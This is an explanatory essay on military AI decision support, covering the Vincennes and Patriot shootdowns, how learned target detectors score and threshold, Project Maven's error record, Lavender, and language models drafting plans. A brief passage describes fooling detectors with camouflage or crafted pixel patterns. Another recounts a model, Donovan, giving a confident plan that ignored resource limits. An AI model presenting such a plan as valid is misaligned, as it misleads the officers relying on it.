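Strategic Computing was already in decline by the time the Pilot's Associate had its first demonstration. Saul Amarel, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1985, doubted that the programme could ever produce the general-purpose expert system its founders wanted. Programs that developers got working in one setting were hard to move to another. For example, a vision system for a self-driving vehicle was no use in a factory.

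Marsh quotes a good explanation for this from Mike McCown, a researcher at the Air Force's Rome Air Development Center. Rule-based programs were so brittle that experts and programmers had to keep updating the rules, which McCown thought was unacceptable in a quickly changing world.

Budget politics added to Strategic Computing's problems. Congress cut military research at the end of 1985, which cost DARPA $47.5 million. A new deficit law then required across-the-board cuts, and President Reagan exempted the "Star Wars" missile defence programme, so the cuts fell more heavily on other defence projects. DARPA stopped mentioning Strategic Computing in its reports to Congress after 1988. According to Salisbury, the programme's AI goals had disappeared by 1990, and a high-performance computing programme replaced it.

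Salisbury concludes that the programme "over-promised and under-delivered". The Good Science Project is kinder, on the grounds that the Pilot's Associate showed researchers which problems they still had to solve. Salisbury seems right about the promise of general machine intelligence, but the tools at Pearl Harbor are the best argument against that verdict. Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) recounts that DARPA commissioned the history and later stopped paying for it. An office director had worried that a favourable book would look like a whitewash and that DARPA's enemies would use an unfavourable one against the agency.

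### A learning system from 1967

Some military research on learning systems came before TATR, though McCown's complaint might suggest that militaries turned to learning only after written rules had failed. Monti Callero, who later led the work on TATR, built a learning system for a doctoral thesis at Stanford. *An Adaptive Command and Control System Utilizing Heuristic Learning Processes* (Callero, 1967) dealt with how to assign defensive missiles to incoming nuclear ones.

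A shot that helps now can weaken the defense overall. Suppose two defensive sites can both reach the first attacking missile, but only one of them can protect two other cities. If that site fires at the first missile, it makes the first city safer but may have nothing left to fire when the next missiles arrive. Callero used the simplest policy, firing at everything within range, as the baseline to improve on.

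Callero's program gave each possible assignment a score and chose the lowest:

score = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ

Each *f* is a feature that Callero defined to measure a way the assignment would weaken the defence. Each *w* is a weight for how much that feature matters. The program went through simulated attacks, examined how its choices had turned out and adjusted the weights to favour better ones. Callero took the idea partly from Arthur Samuel's checkers program.

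In an invented example of how the weights work, assignment A scores 2 for immediate danger to cities and 5 for using up missiles, while assignment B scores 4 and 1. With both weights at 1, the totals are 7 for A and 5 for B, and the program picks B because it has the lower total. If training raises the weight on immediate danger to 3, the totals become 11 and 13, and the program picks A.

In the simulations, the weights stabilized and the decisions improved. This was a true learned model, although people had chosen its features, and it was easier to read than some of the hand-written programs that came later. Callero could print the weights in a table, but the table contained no reason for any of them except that they had worked in simulated attacks.

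ARPA (now DARPA) paid for part of this research. Edward Feigenbaum, the computer scientist who directed it, was also developing DENDRAL, one of the first expert systems. So the same people were working on both methods in the 1960s, and Callero moved from learning to written rules.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

The staffs who used DART and the Navy's planning aid at Pearl Harbor could wait an hour or more for an answer, but air defence crews have only minutes. In 1988 and again in 2003, American crews supervising systems with hand-written engagement logic shot down aircraft that were no threat to them.

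On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* destroyed an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship had Aegis, a combat system that tracks many aircraft at once by radar and helps the crew to engage them. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, published as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). This was the US military investigating itself, without access to the wreckage or the flight recorders. But Fogarty did have the ship's data tapes, and they contradicted the crew:

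| | Aegis tapes | What crew members reported or remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder signal | Mode III, which civilian and military aircraft both use | Mode II, with a code that the crew linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude around the time of firing | Over 12,000 feet and climbing | About 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |

Aegis did not identify the airliner as a fighter. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, stressed that the system could not determine an aircraft's type and that people had to do so. An operator first labelled the airliner "unknown-assumed enemy" when it flew out over the sea, following a standing instruction that the Pentagon deleted from the public version of the report.

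The F-14 label came from a badly designed control. The identification supervisor had selected the airliner on the screen and was checking its transponder on a separate indicator. The indicator didn't follow the selected aircraft, so someone had to adjust its range by hand. Nobody did for almost 90 seconds, so it stayed set to the area around Bandar Abbas, the joint civilian and military airport that the airliner had just left. Fogarty concluded that it could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another operator put that label on the large display the senior officers were watching.

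After this, people saw what they expected to see. One operator kept calling out, at times shouting, that the aircraft was descending, while the operator's own screen showed it climbing. Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person under stress unconsciously changes the evidence to fit a story. The captain's adviser on air defence passed the reports on without checking the readout on his own console, and later testified that he had trusted people over data. The large display couldn't show altitude, so nobody could spot the mistake by glancing at it.

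The captain, Will Rogers, was also in a gun battle with Iranian boats. He had about three minutes and 40 seconds to decide after first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat. One officer jumped up and said that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this. On another American ship, the *Sides*, two crew members thought the aircraft was a regular pilgrim flight. They said they had told their tactical officer, who didn't remember it.

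Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from the ship's computers. The crew would have done better to trust that data, whereas the usual worry is automation bias, in which people trust a machine too much.

The Pentagon also deleted most of the rules of engagement, but Fogarty found that Rogers had followed them. Under the rules, the captain's first duty was to defend the ship, and he didn't have to wait for an attack. Crowe argued that the mistaken F-14 label made little difference. Without it, the contact would still have been an assumed enemy flying towards the ship and ignoring its warnings, and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. The airliner's pilot was probably not listening to the distress frequency that carried the warnings, so he had little chance to show that the plane was harmless.

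General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought that the false reports of a descent might have been "pivotal". The timing gives his view some support. Rogers had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 nautical miles, but he held off when the aircraft reached that range, partly because the ship had detected no fighter radar. He decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report that the aircraft was descending.

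If Crowe is right, the fault lay in a rule that treated unidentified aircraft as hostile, and even a perfectly accurate crew might have shot down the airliner. Crist's account implies instead that one look at a screen could have saved 290 people. The tapes can't show which of them is right, because they recorded what most operators did at their consoles but not what Rogers or his adviser did at theirs.

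Even so, the tapes mattered a great deal for accountability, because without them investigators would have had to rely on several witnesses whose sincere accounts were wrong in the same way. Crowe had first told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasted those statements with Fogarty's findings that it was climbing and inside the corridor.

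Crist issued a letter of censure to the air defence adviser, but the secretary of defense, Frank Carlucci, had it withdrawn, and nobody faced discipline. Fogarty recommended showing altitude on the large display and making the transponder indicator follow the selected aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Carlucci promised to modify the displays and introduce psychological testing for Aegis operators.

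### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot crews made almost the opposite mistake during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, Patriot batteries shot down an American and a British fighter in separate incidents, killing three people. A Patriot system also mistakenly tracked a third friendly fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

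Patriot is a borderline case of decision support. A psychologist who worked on it wrote for CNAS, a Washington think tank, in 2017 that it has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode, and called it one of the first American tactical systems that could use lethal force with minimal human oversight. MIT Technology Review reported that in 2003 the Army had set its 40 Patriot batteries to a high degree of automation.

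The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado fighter shows what the software did and what the crew did. Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and displayed it as heading for the battery. The criteria programmed for such missiles were very broad because they had to cover many types from around the world. The crew queried the aircraft's transponder and got no reply. They believed the display, and the rules of engagement let them fire in self-defence. They had about a minute to decide, but if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed.

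A person had written the criterion, and the system applied it as written, but it was too broad for a sky full of friendly aircraft. In its 2005 summary on Patriot, the Defense Science Board similarly found that the whole system's largely automatic operation was a poor match for conditions in Iraq. It said the Army had trained operators "to trust the system's software". It also found that a battery could be "very much alone", with weak links even to its own headquarters, so a crew that doubted the display had little to check it against.

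Robert McArthur, a consultant whom Marsh quotes, warned in the 1980s that people would think expert systems did their thinking for them and would lose their own expertise. The Patriot crews' training encouraged this. But the system shot down eight or nine Iraqi missiles, and the board called it a "substantial success". A crew that questioned every classification might have let one of those missiles through. Still, two of the system's ten or eleven kills were friendly aircraft, so trusting it also did serious harm.

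### Oversight without machine learning

Telling crews to trust their machines more would have helped on the *Vincennes* but made things worse in Iraq, where the crew needed to trust theirs less. Both crews lacked a quick way to check whether the machine was right. On the *Vincennes*, the evidence was on a console within reach, but the adviser needed a reason to look at it. For the Patriot crew, the evidence was outside the battery, with other radars and headquarters that could have had the positions of friendly aircraft.

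Readable rules did little for either crew, because a crew with one minute, or even four, can't analyze the system. Testers with more time could have studied Patriot's missile criteria before the war and asked which friendly aircraft would meet them. They could also have noticed that the Aegis indicator stayed behind when its target moved.

Not everyone could read the rules, either. The Pentagon withheld the instruction behind the "assumed enemy" label on the *Vincennes*, and SpaceNews reported that the board's full study of Patriot is classified. Outsiders judging whether those rules were reasonable can see some of what the system did and have to guess at the rest, much as they would with a learned model.

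## How a learned model detects and scores targets

Patriot's programmers wrote the criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile, so a tester with access could have checked whether a friendly jet's flight would meet them. A learned model's criteria come from training on labelled examples, so a tester has no written version to check.

### From labelled examples to a score

People must first label the examples a model learns from. The Department of Defense memo that founded Project Maven, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), listed "a data-labeling effort" first among the team's tasks. Maven's first detectors were to find 38 classes of object in drone video, according to the department's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of journalist Katrina Manson's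 book about Maven, reports that training a single detector might take 10,000 accurately labelled images.

The developers then choose a general formula with adjustable parameters. An invented model with three parameters can be trained by hand. It uses two measurements of a vehicle: *L*, its length in metres minus 5, and *N*, the number of other vehicles within 50 metres.

*z* = *w*₁*L* + *w*₂*N* + *b*

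score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The second line converts *z* into a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means the vehicle is more likely to be military. Before training, all three parameters are zero, so every vehicle scores 0.5.

A loss function measures how badly the scores fit the labels. A common one is −ln(score) for a vehicle labelled military and −ln(1 − score) for one labelled civilian. A vehicle labelled military adds a loss of 0.11 if it scores 0.9 and 2.30 if it scores 0.1, so confident mistakes add the most loss.

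After each example, the training procedure nudges every parameter in the direction that reduces the loss. For this formula, the change to a parameter is 0.1 × (label − score) × measurement. The label is 1 for military and 0 for civilian, the measurement for *b* is always 1, and 0.1 is a step size that the developer picks. Suppose there are two examples, a 9-metre military truck with three vehicles near it and a 12-metre civilian bus on its own:

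| Stage of training | Score of the military truck | Score of the civilian bus |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After one step on the truck | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| After one step on the bus | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| After three passes over both | 0.57 | 0.09 |

Adjusting the parameters to fit the truck example also raises the bus's score, because both vehicles are long. Adjusting them to fit the bus example corrects this but makes the truck's score less accurate. Training therefore goes over the examples many times, until the parameters fit most of them reasonably well.

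After three passes, *w*₁ is −0.34 and *w*₂ is 0.54. The score now depends heavily on neighbouring vehicles, because the only military vehicle in the training data had others nearby. The bus scores 0.71 in a traffic jam with six other vehicles, while the truck scores 0.21 when parked alone. Nobody decided that groups of vehicles are military. Training on pictures of lone trucks and queues of buses would correct the mistake, but someone would have to think of collecting them.

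An image detector works on pixel values instead of two measurements. It passes them through many layers of calculation with perhaps millions of parameters, and outputs a location as well as a score. It is still trained in small steps that reduce a loss.

The last part is the threshold, the score above which the program flags a case. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Maven's first users saw detections flicker on the screen because the software assessed each frame of video separately. If the threshold is 0.5 and a parked car scores 0.52, 0.48 and 0.51 in successive frames, its marker disappears and comes back although the car hasn't moved.

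### What replaces the rule trace

An officer can still find out why the small model flagged the bus. The bus's length lowered *z* by 2.38 and its neighbours raised it by 3.25, so the neighbours caused the flag. The officer can then object that a bus stuck in traffic would also have neighbours.

An image detector can produce the same kind of record, an exact list of every multiplication and addition. The list doesn't help a person because it contains millions of numbers, and usually none of them represents a turret or a wheel.

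Engineers instead use rougher tools such as saliency maps, which colour each part of an image by how strongly it affects the score. One way to make such a map is to cover one patch at a time and run the detector again. Suppose a picture of a tank scores 0.83, but scores 0.35 with the turret covered and 0.80 with the trees behind the tank covered. The score evidently depended far more on the turret than on the trees.

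Showing which parts of an image affected a model's result can expose a bad criterion. In *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a poor classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed its results to 27 students who had studied machine learning, and 10 trusted it. After the students saw which parts of the images had affected the results, only 3 did.

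A saliency map shows which pixels influenced the model's score, but not what about them mattered. If it highlights a truck bed, the model may be responding specifically to launch tubes or to any long, thin load, such as drainpipes. An analyst may find the map convincing in either case.

Some saliency maps don't depend much on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced a model's trained parameters with random ones and found that some popular methods still produced much the same map. Those methods were mostly tracing edges in the image. Other methods passed the test, so a military that buys such a tool needs to know which method the tool uses.

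Even a good saliency map covers only one image, so nobody can use a set of them to predict how the model will score other images. In the invented airfield example, the inspector who changed TATR-style rules could predict the effect on airfields that weren't in the table.

With images, an analyst can often make a better check by looking at the picture, so it matters how the software displays a detection. Manson recounts that Maven's team in Somalia had to choose between marking a person with a box and covering them with a blob, which might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder that the analyst needed to see.

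### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 10,000 vehicles cross an area in a day and 100 of them are military, so the base rate is 1 per cent. A model catches 90 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. Someone then raises the threshold, so that it catches 60 per cent and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent:

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles caught | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
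| Civilian vehicles wrongly flagged | 495 of 9,900 | About 50 of 9,900 |
| Share of flags that are right | 90 / 585, about 15% | 60 / 110, about 55% |

With the lower threshold, more than five out of six flags are wrong, although 5 per cent sounds like a small error. Civilian vehicles outnumber military ones by 99 to 1, so a small share of them is still a large number. In general,

share of flags that are right = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

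where *b* is the base rate, *c* is the share of military vehicles caught and *f* is the share of civilian vehicles wrongly flagged.

A single accuracy figure does not distinguish missed targets from false alarms. With the lower threshold, the model classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, or 95 per cent. A program that never flagged anything would score 99 per cent, even though it would miss every target.

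The share of the same model's flags that are correct also depends on how common military vehicles are where it is used. Near the front, where perhaps half of all vehicles are military, the lower threshold would produce 4,500 correct flags and 250 wrong ones out of 10,000 vehicles, so 95 per cent of flags would be right. On a quiet road with 10 military vehicles in 10,000, under 2 per cent would be right. This difference arises with the same model parameters, and the vehicles in both places may look exactly like those in the training pictures.

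A model can lose its calibration, the agreement between stated probability and observed frequency, when its training data contains a different mix of vehicles from the data it is used on. Military vehicles are rare, so developers often train on data in which they are more common. A score of 0.95 may then be right about 95 per cent of the time on the training mix but far less often on a real road.

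A model's confidence score can be much higher than its accuracy. Air Force Times reports that in a 2021 US Air Force experiment, a targeting program was about 25 per cent accurate in real conditions, while its confidence score was 90 per cent. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. An officer who saw only the confidence score would have had good reason to rely on the program.

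### The decision inside the threshold

In the example of the 10,000 vehicles, the higher threshold produces about 445 fewer false flags but misses 30 more military vehicles. It is better only if missing a military vehicle is less than about 15 times as bad as wrongly flagging a civilian one (445 / 30 ≈ 15). Training can't determine which threshold is better, because the labels record only which vehicles are military, not how bad each mistake would be.

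The answer also depends on what happens after the model flags a vehicle. If an analyst spends one minute checking each flag, the 495 false ones take about eight hours, which a commander who fears an ambush might gladly accept. If flagged vehicles go onto a strike list and reviewers are in a hurry, the same errors put hundreds of drivers and passengers at risk.

TATR kept orders from higher command in a policy file that an officer could read. A learned model's threshold may appear in the software only as 0.7, and an engineer may have chosen it because it made the display less cluttered. A commander can't tell from that number how many civilian vehicles the program will flag. The developers would have to supply a table like the one above, with a realistic base rate for the area, and the military would have to record who chose between the columns.

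### Project Maven's record

Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven, began with a modest demonstration. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), his colleague paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. The demonstration impressed the deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, who approved the project in April 2017.

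Cukor said publicly that year that the software would let one analyst do two or three times as much work, and that AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon". But Manson writes in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* that Cukor and his backers meant from the outset to use AI to target people and objects. The software's purpose affects where the threshold should be set, because a false-alarm rate that an analyst can tolerate may be far too high for a target list.

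The first models went to Somalia at the end of 2017. They flagged so many objects that the analysts soon stopped using them. According to *Point, click, destroy*, some models labelled clouds as school buses, and in Afghanistan in 2018 the software labelled trees as people and rocks as buildings. Kraus reports that more than half of the detections were wrong even after a contractor had helped the operators in Somalia make some use of the models.

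The software also had successes. During one live raid, a model detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. On another occasion, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into the view of a drone that was about to strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the shepherd in less than a second.

These stories are compatible with the complaints about false alarms. They show that the model detected people whom analysts missed or were slow to see, and a low threshold makes such detections more likely. They don't show how often the model flagged a bush with nobody in it.

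Air Force Times reports the best-known accuracy figures, from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent. The models have changed since then, so these figures are out of date. They are also hard to interpret, because 60 per cent could mean that Maven found six out of ten real objects or that six out of ten of its labels were right. Those two numbers can differ widely, as the example above shows.

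Later figures mostly concern speed. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which had taken over Maven's image recognition, told Defense One (2025) that the delay between an object's appearance and its detection had fallen by 80 per cent. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* mentions "high accuracy" but gives no number. An NGA official told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the US could hit in a day from under a hundred to a thousand. At a thousand targets a day, each percentage point of error that human review fails to catch would mean ten wrong targets a day.

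*Point, click, destroy* reports that long after its deployment in Ukraine, Maven still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre assessed. At that rate, a search of 1,000 square kilometres, an area smaller than Greater London, would produce 10,000 incorrect detections. Analysts presumably discard most of these quickly, but doing so still takes time.

Better detection could still save lives if it helped crews notice civilians in time, as in the shepherd's case. A member of Maven's team told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human", but the 2024 figures contradict this. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

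Much of the public detail about Maven comes from Manson's interviews with people who built or used it. Maven's budget is classified, and journalists have tried for years without success to get its records through freedom of information requests. Kraus wonders whether Manson's sources sometimes gave her a selective account, though they did tell her about the school buses.

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it processes in use. Maven models with success rates of 70 per cent in Afghanistan fell to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Since people look much the same in both countries, the models' criteria evidently depended on the background, much as the small model's depended on neighbouring vehicles.

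A model can become less accurate when the landscape is damaged or looks different from its training images. Probasco and colleagues give the example that a model trained to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston may do badly in Germany or Russia, where the land and buildings look different. In Ukraine, Maven's models struggled with snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had blown off. A human analyst who had never seen a tank without a turret would probably still recognize one.

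Rule-based systems and learned models fail differently in unfamiliar conditions. In the invented airfield program, no rule covered underground fuel tanks, so Alder dropped off the list, and an officer could have noticed the gap. An ordinary image detector, by contrast, returns a score for any image. A turretless tank may score 0.2, the same as an empty field, and the analyst would not be able to see from the screen that the model had no relevant training.

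Users sometimes notice when performance drops. Soldiers told Probasco (2024, *Building the Tech Coalition*) that they had seen an algorithm get worse as the weather changed, and the developers then improved it. But soldiers mainly see false alarms, because these appear on the screen. They may not find out that the system missed a tank until the tank fires at them.

### Retraining

The usual remedy for distribution shift is to collect new examples and retrain the model. Bateman and Manson discuss a case in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026). After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Americans gathered more satellite images, including pictures of the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv, and had technology companies retrain the models overnight. The models started to detect objects, and the Americans began passing locations to the Ukrainians, up to 267 in a day.

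Retraining a model on new examples can make it worse at ones it already handled well. One step of training on the bus cut the truck's score from 0.79 to 0.26, even though the truck hadn't changed. Similarly, training on snow scenes can make a model worse at desert scenes, because both depend on the same parameters. Developers can reduce the problem by mixing old examples in with the new ones, but they have to rerun the old tests to find out whether it worked.

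A threshold can also become outdated when the model is retrained. If scores generally rise, more vehicles will pass a cut-off of 0.7 than before, even though nobody has changed it. Officers who learned from experience that detections scoring above 0.8 were usually correct may find that this is no longer true.

Manson also mentions that algorithms tend to become less accurate with use. Use doesn't change a detector whose parameters are fixed, so if its accuracy falls between updates, the weather, the enemy or the sensor has changed. After an update, the new parameters could also be the cause. To tell these causes apart, an investigator needs a copy of the exact version that was running. Maven's developers worked in 90-day cycles with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, so a model used in a January strike might be out of service by May.

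### Deliberate deception

Unlike jungle or snowfall, an enemy deliberately tries to make a model fail. The ICRC warns that deceptive behaviour by enemy forces can quickly make training data obsolete. If soldiers learn that a model detects vehicles in groups, they can drive them separately. If they learn that it relies on turrets, they can cover the turrets or put dummy ones on old cars.

Ordinary camouflage is already effective. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because they are all camouflaged. He thinks it works better in massive offensives, where forces don't hide. His figure is one supplier's estimate for drones that find targets themselves, but their software does the same job as a detector that advises an analyst.

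An enemy with technical skill may also be able to design a pattern that changes a model's score without looking suspicious to a person. They could work out which pixels affect the score most, as a saliency map does, and change those first. The ICRC points out that operators often can't detect this kind of manipulation. Rule-based systems can be deceived too, since anyone who knew TATR's 25 per cent rule could have moved a few aircraft under cover. But TATR's developers could see that loophole by reading their rule, whereas a detector's developers have to search for loopholes by experiment.

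### Lavender and labels for people

An analyst can check a vehicle detection by looking at the vehicle. Membership of an armed group cannot be checked by sight, so a model that scores people has to use proxy labels and measurements.

The main public source on Lavender is an article by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, *"Lavender": The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* (2024), in +972 Magazine. Six Israeli intelligence officers spoke to Abraham anonymously. They said Lavender gave nearly everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and at its peak it marked 37,000 people. One officer said the number marked kept changing because it depended on where the military set the threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative.

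A person who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. A model trained on data labelled this way will tend to give high scores to other people who live and communicate like civil defence workers. More data labelled the same way would not help. Even careful labels cover people the intelligence service already knows about, so the model gives high scores to people who resemble existing suspects.

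The measurements are also indirect. In a 2021 book quoted by Abraham, the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes how to build a machine of this kind. The book lists features that could raise a person's score, including changing phones every few months, changing address often and being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant. These features might identify militants in peacetime, but after October 2023 most people in Gaza had to leave their homes, and many lost or shared phones. If Lavender used these features, the war caused a distribution shift.

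Abraham's sources said that intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The military then approved wide use of the system's lists. If the reported error rate of about 10 per cent held for all 37,000 people Lavender marked, about 3,700 were marked wrongly.

That would be a very low rate of false flags by the standards of the vehicle example. Gaza had about 2.3 million people, so 3,700 is less than 0.2 per cent of those who weren't militants. That is still thousands of people, because the model scored almost the entire population. The 10 per cent figure may also be too low. The checkers had only other intelligence to compare a person with, which may have contained the same mistakes, and not everyone affiliated with Hamas is a fighter whom soldiers may lawfully attack.

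Abraham's sources described another program, Where's Daddy?, which tracked marked people and sent an alert when they entered their family homes. Such an alert needs only a simple rule about location, but any mistake in the score carries over to it. If a militant has given his phone to a relative, the rule can work as designed and still result in a strike on the wrong person.

The Israeli military denies the central claim. It told the Guardian in 2024 that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The dispute remains open because nobody outside the military can inspect the software and Abraham's sources are anonymous. But the officers' account is detailed, and a database can contain scores calculated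 by a model. If this one doesn't, analysts must have used some other criterion to decide which records made a person a target, and the military hasn't published it.

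## How language models draft plans and assessments

A language model can turn intelligence reports into a written assessment of what an enemy may do, or turn a commander's request into a course of action. It is a learned model, like Maven's image detectors, but developers train it to predict the next piece of a text. An analyst can compare a detector's box with the image underneath, but there is nothing similar to check a plan against, so officers may find out whether it was any good only by carrying it out.

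### From a prompt to a plan

Suppose an officer types, "Give me a course of action for getting the brigade across the river by dawn." The software adds text to this request, such as the developers' standing instructions, the format of a military order and the brigade's current position. Engineers call the combined text the prompt.

Many systems also search a collection of documents for relevant passages and copy them into the prompt. The software has usually already converted each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects have similar lists. It retrieves the passages whose lists are closest to the request's. The DAF-MIT AI Accelerator, a research partnership between the US Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes such a platform for teams that defend military networks. The platform drafts plans and reports from the operators' own documents,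 and the operators edit the text and accept or reject proposed changes.

Retrieval lets a model use last night's reports without retraining, but the search can miss relevant ones. If engineers reported damage to "crossing site 4" and the search doesn't connect that name with the river, the model will draft the plan without the report, and nothing in the draft will show that it is missing.

The program then writes the plan by drawing one piece of text at a time from the model's probabilities. Suppose the draft has reached "The brigade will cross at the", and the model gives "northern" a probability of 0.6, "southern" 0.3 and "old" 0.1. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how strongly the draw favours likely pieces:

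adjusted probability of piece *i* = *p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / (*p*₁^(1/*T*) + *p*₂^(1/*T*) + …)

With *T* at 1, the probabilities stay the same. With *T* at 0.5, they become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the model picks "northern" more often.

At a temperature of 1, two runs will choose the same crossing 46 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). Once the model has written "northern", it will probably put the artillery, the fuel and the traffic control near the northern bridge, because what it writes next depends on what it has already written. Two officers who type the same request can therefore get coherent plans for different bridges. If a plan contained ten choices as open as this one, two runs would match on all ten about once in 2,400 attempts.

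The 0.6 is a probability about text, not the chance that the northern crossing will succeed or is the better choice, so an officer couldn't use it as an analyst uses a well-calibrated detector's score.

Even with the random draw turned off, two runs may differ if someone has added a document to the collection, if the supplier has updated the model, or if tiny rounding differences on the server change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks.

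### What a planner with stated constraints guarantees

A rule-based planner works from limits and goals that people have written down. Suppose a force has 10 transport aircraft. A field hospital needs 4 of them, an engineer company 5 and a radar 3, and the commander has ruled that the hospital must go. The planner tries each combination that includes the hospital:

| Load | Aircraft needed | Within the limit? |
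|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 4 | Yes |
| Hospital and radar | 7 | Yes |
| Hospital and engineers | 9 | Yes |
| Hospital, engineers and radar | 12 | No |

If the staff have given the engineers a higher value than the radar, the planner recommends sending the hospital and the engineers. As long as its figures are right and its code has no bugs, it will never return a plan that needs 12 aircraft. It tries every combination, so no permitted plan scores higher than the one it recommends. If it finds no plan, the staff know that none exists within the limits they set.

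A language model offers no such guarantees. It may well produce the right answer here, but it may also write a confidently worded order that moves all three units. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a similar failure in a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025. A team asked for a plan from Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The plan looked valid but ignored the limits on the team's resources, which the players noticed only after half an hour. One of them still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." This is one anecdote about a model from 2024, but a rule-based planner with those limits written into it would have rejected the plan at once.

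In exchange, a language model offers breadth. The hospital is useless until engineers have cleared a site for it, but the aircraft planner can account for that only if someone has written it down. A model trained on a huge amount of text may well point it out anyway. It also accepts goals in ordinary language, such as "keep the port usable for aid ships afterwards", which RAND's programmers would have had to break down into rules. The invented airfield program silently dropped Alder because no rule covered underground tanks. A language model would almost certainly have written something about Alder, whether or not it was sensible.

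Wilcox and Metcalf doubt that this breadth extends to new situations. In another exercise, students wrote policy proposals for responding to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither their proposals nor Donovan's output mentioned Taiwan, which was also absent from the exercise materials. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative models can't reason about unprecedented situations because of how they are designed. One omission is weak evidence for such a broad claim, especially because the students also missed Taiwan and tension over Taiwan is not unprecedented.

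Their more practical complaint is that language models are unreliable at calculation and geography. To address this, developers can have the model write a request to other software, such as a route planner, and feed the result back into the prompt. People call a system that carries out a series of such steps an agent. The route planner's guarantees cover the route it returns, but not steps where the model didn't call it or misreported its answer.

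### What militaries are using and testing

Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, has included a language model since late 2024, when Anthropic's Claude became part of it. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), commanders could use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, it could process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude through Maven in the air campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

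Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven also identified the best-placed friendly unit for each target and generated courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. In Klare's report, Stanley does not specify which of these outputs came from the language model. TATR matched munitions to targets using rules and probability tables, and Maven may do it in much the same way, so there is not enough evidence here to say that a language model planned the strikes.

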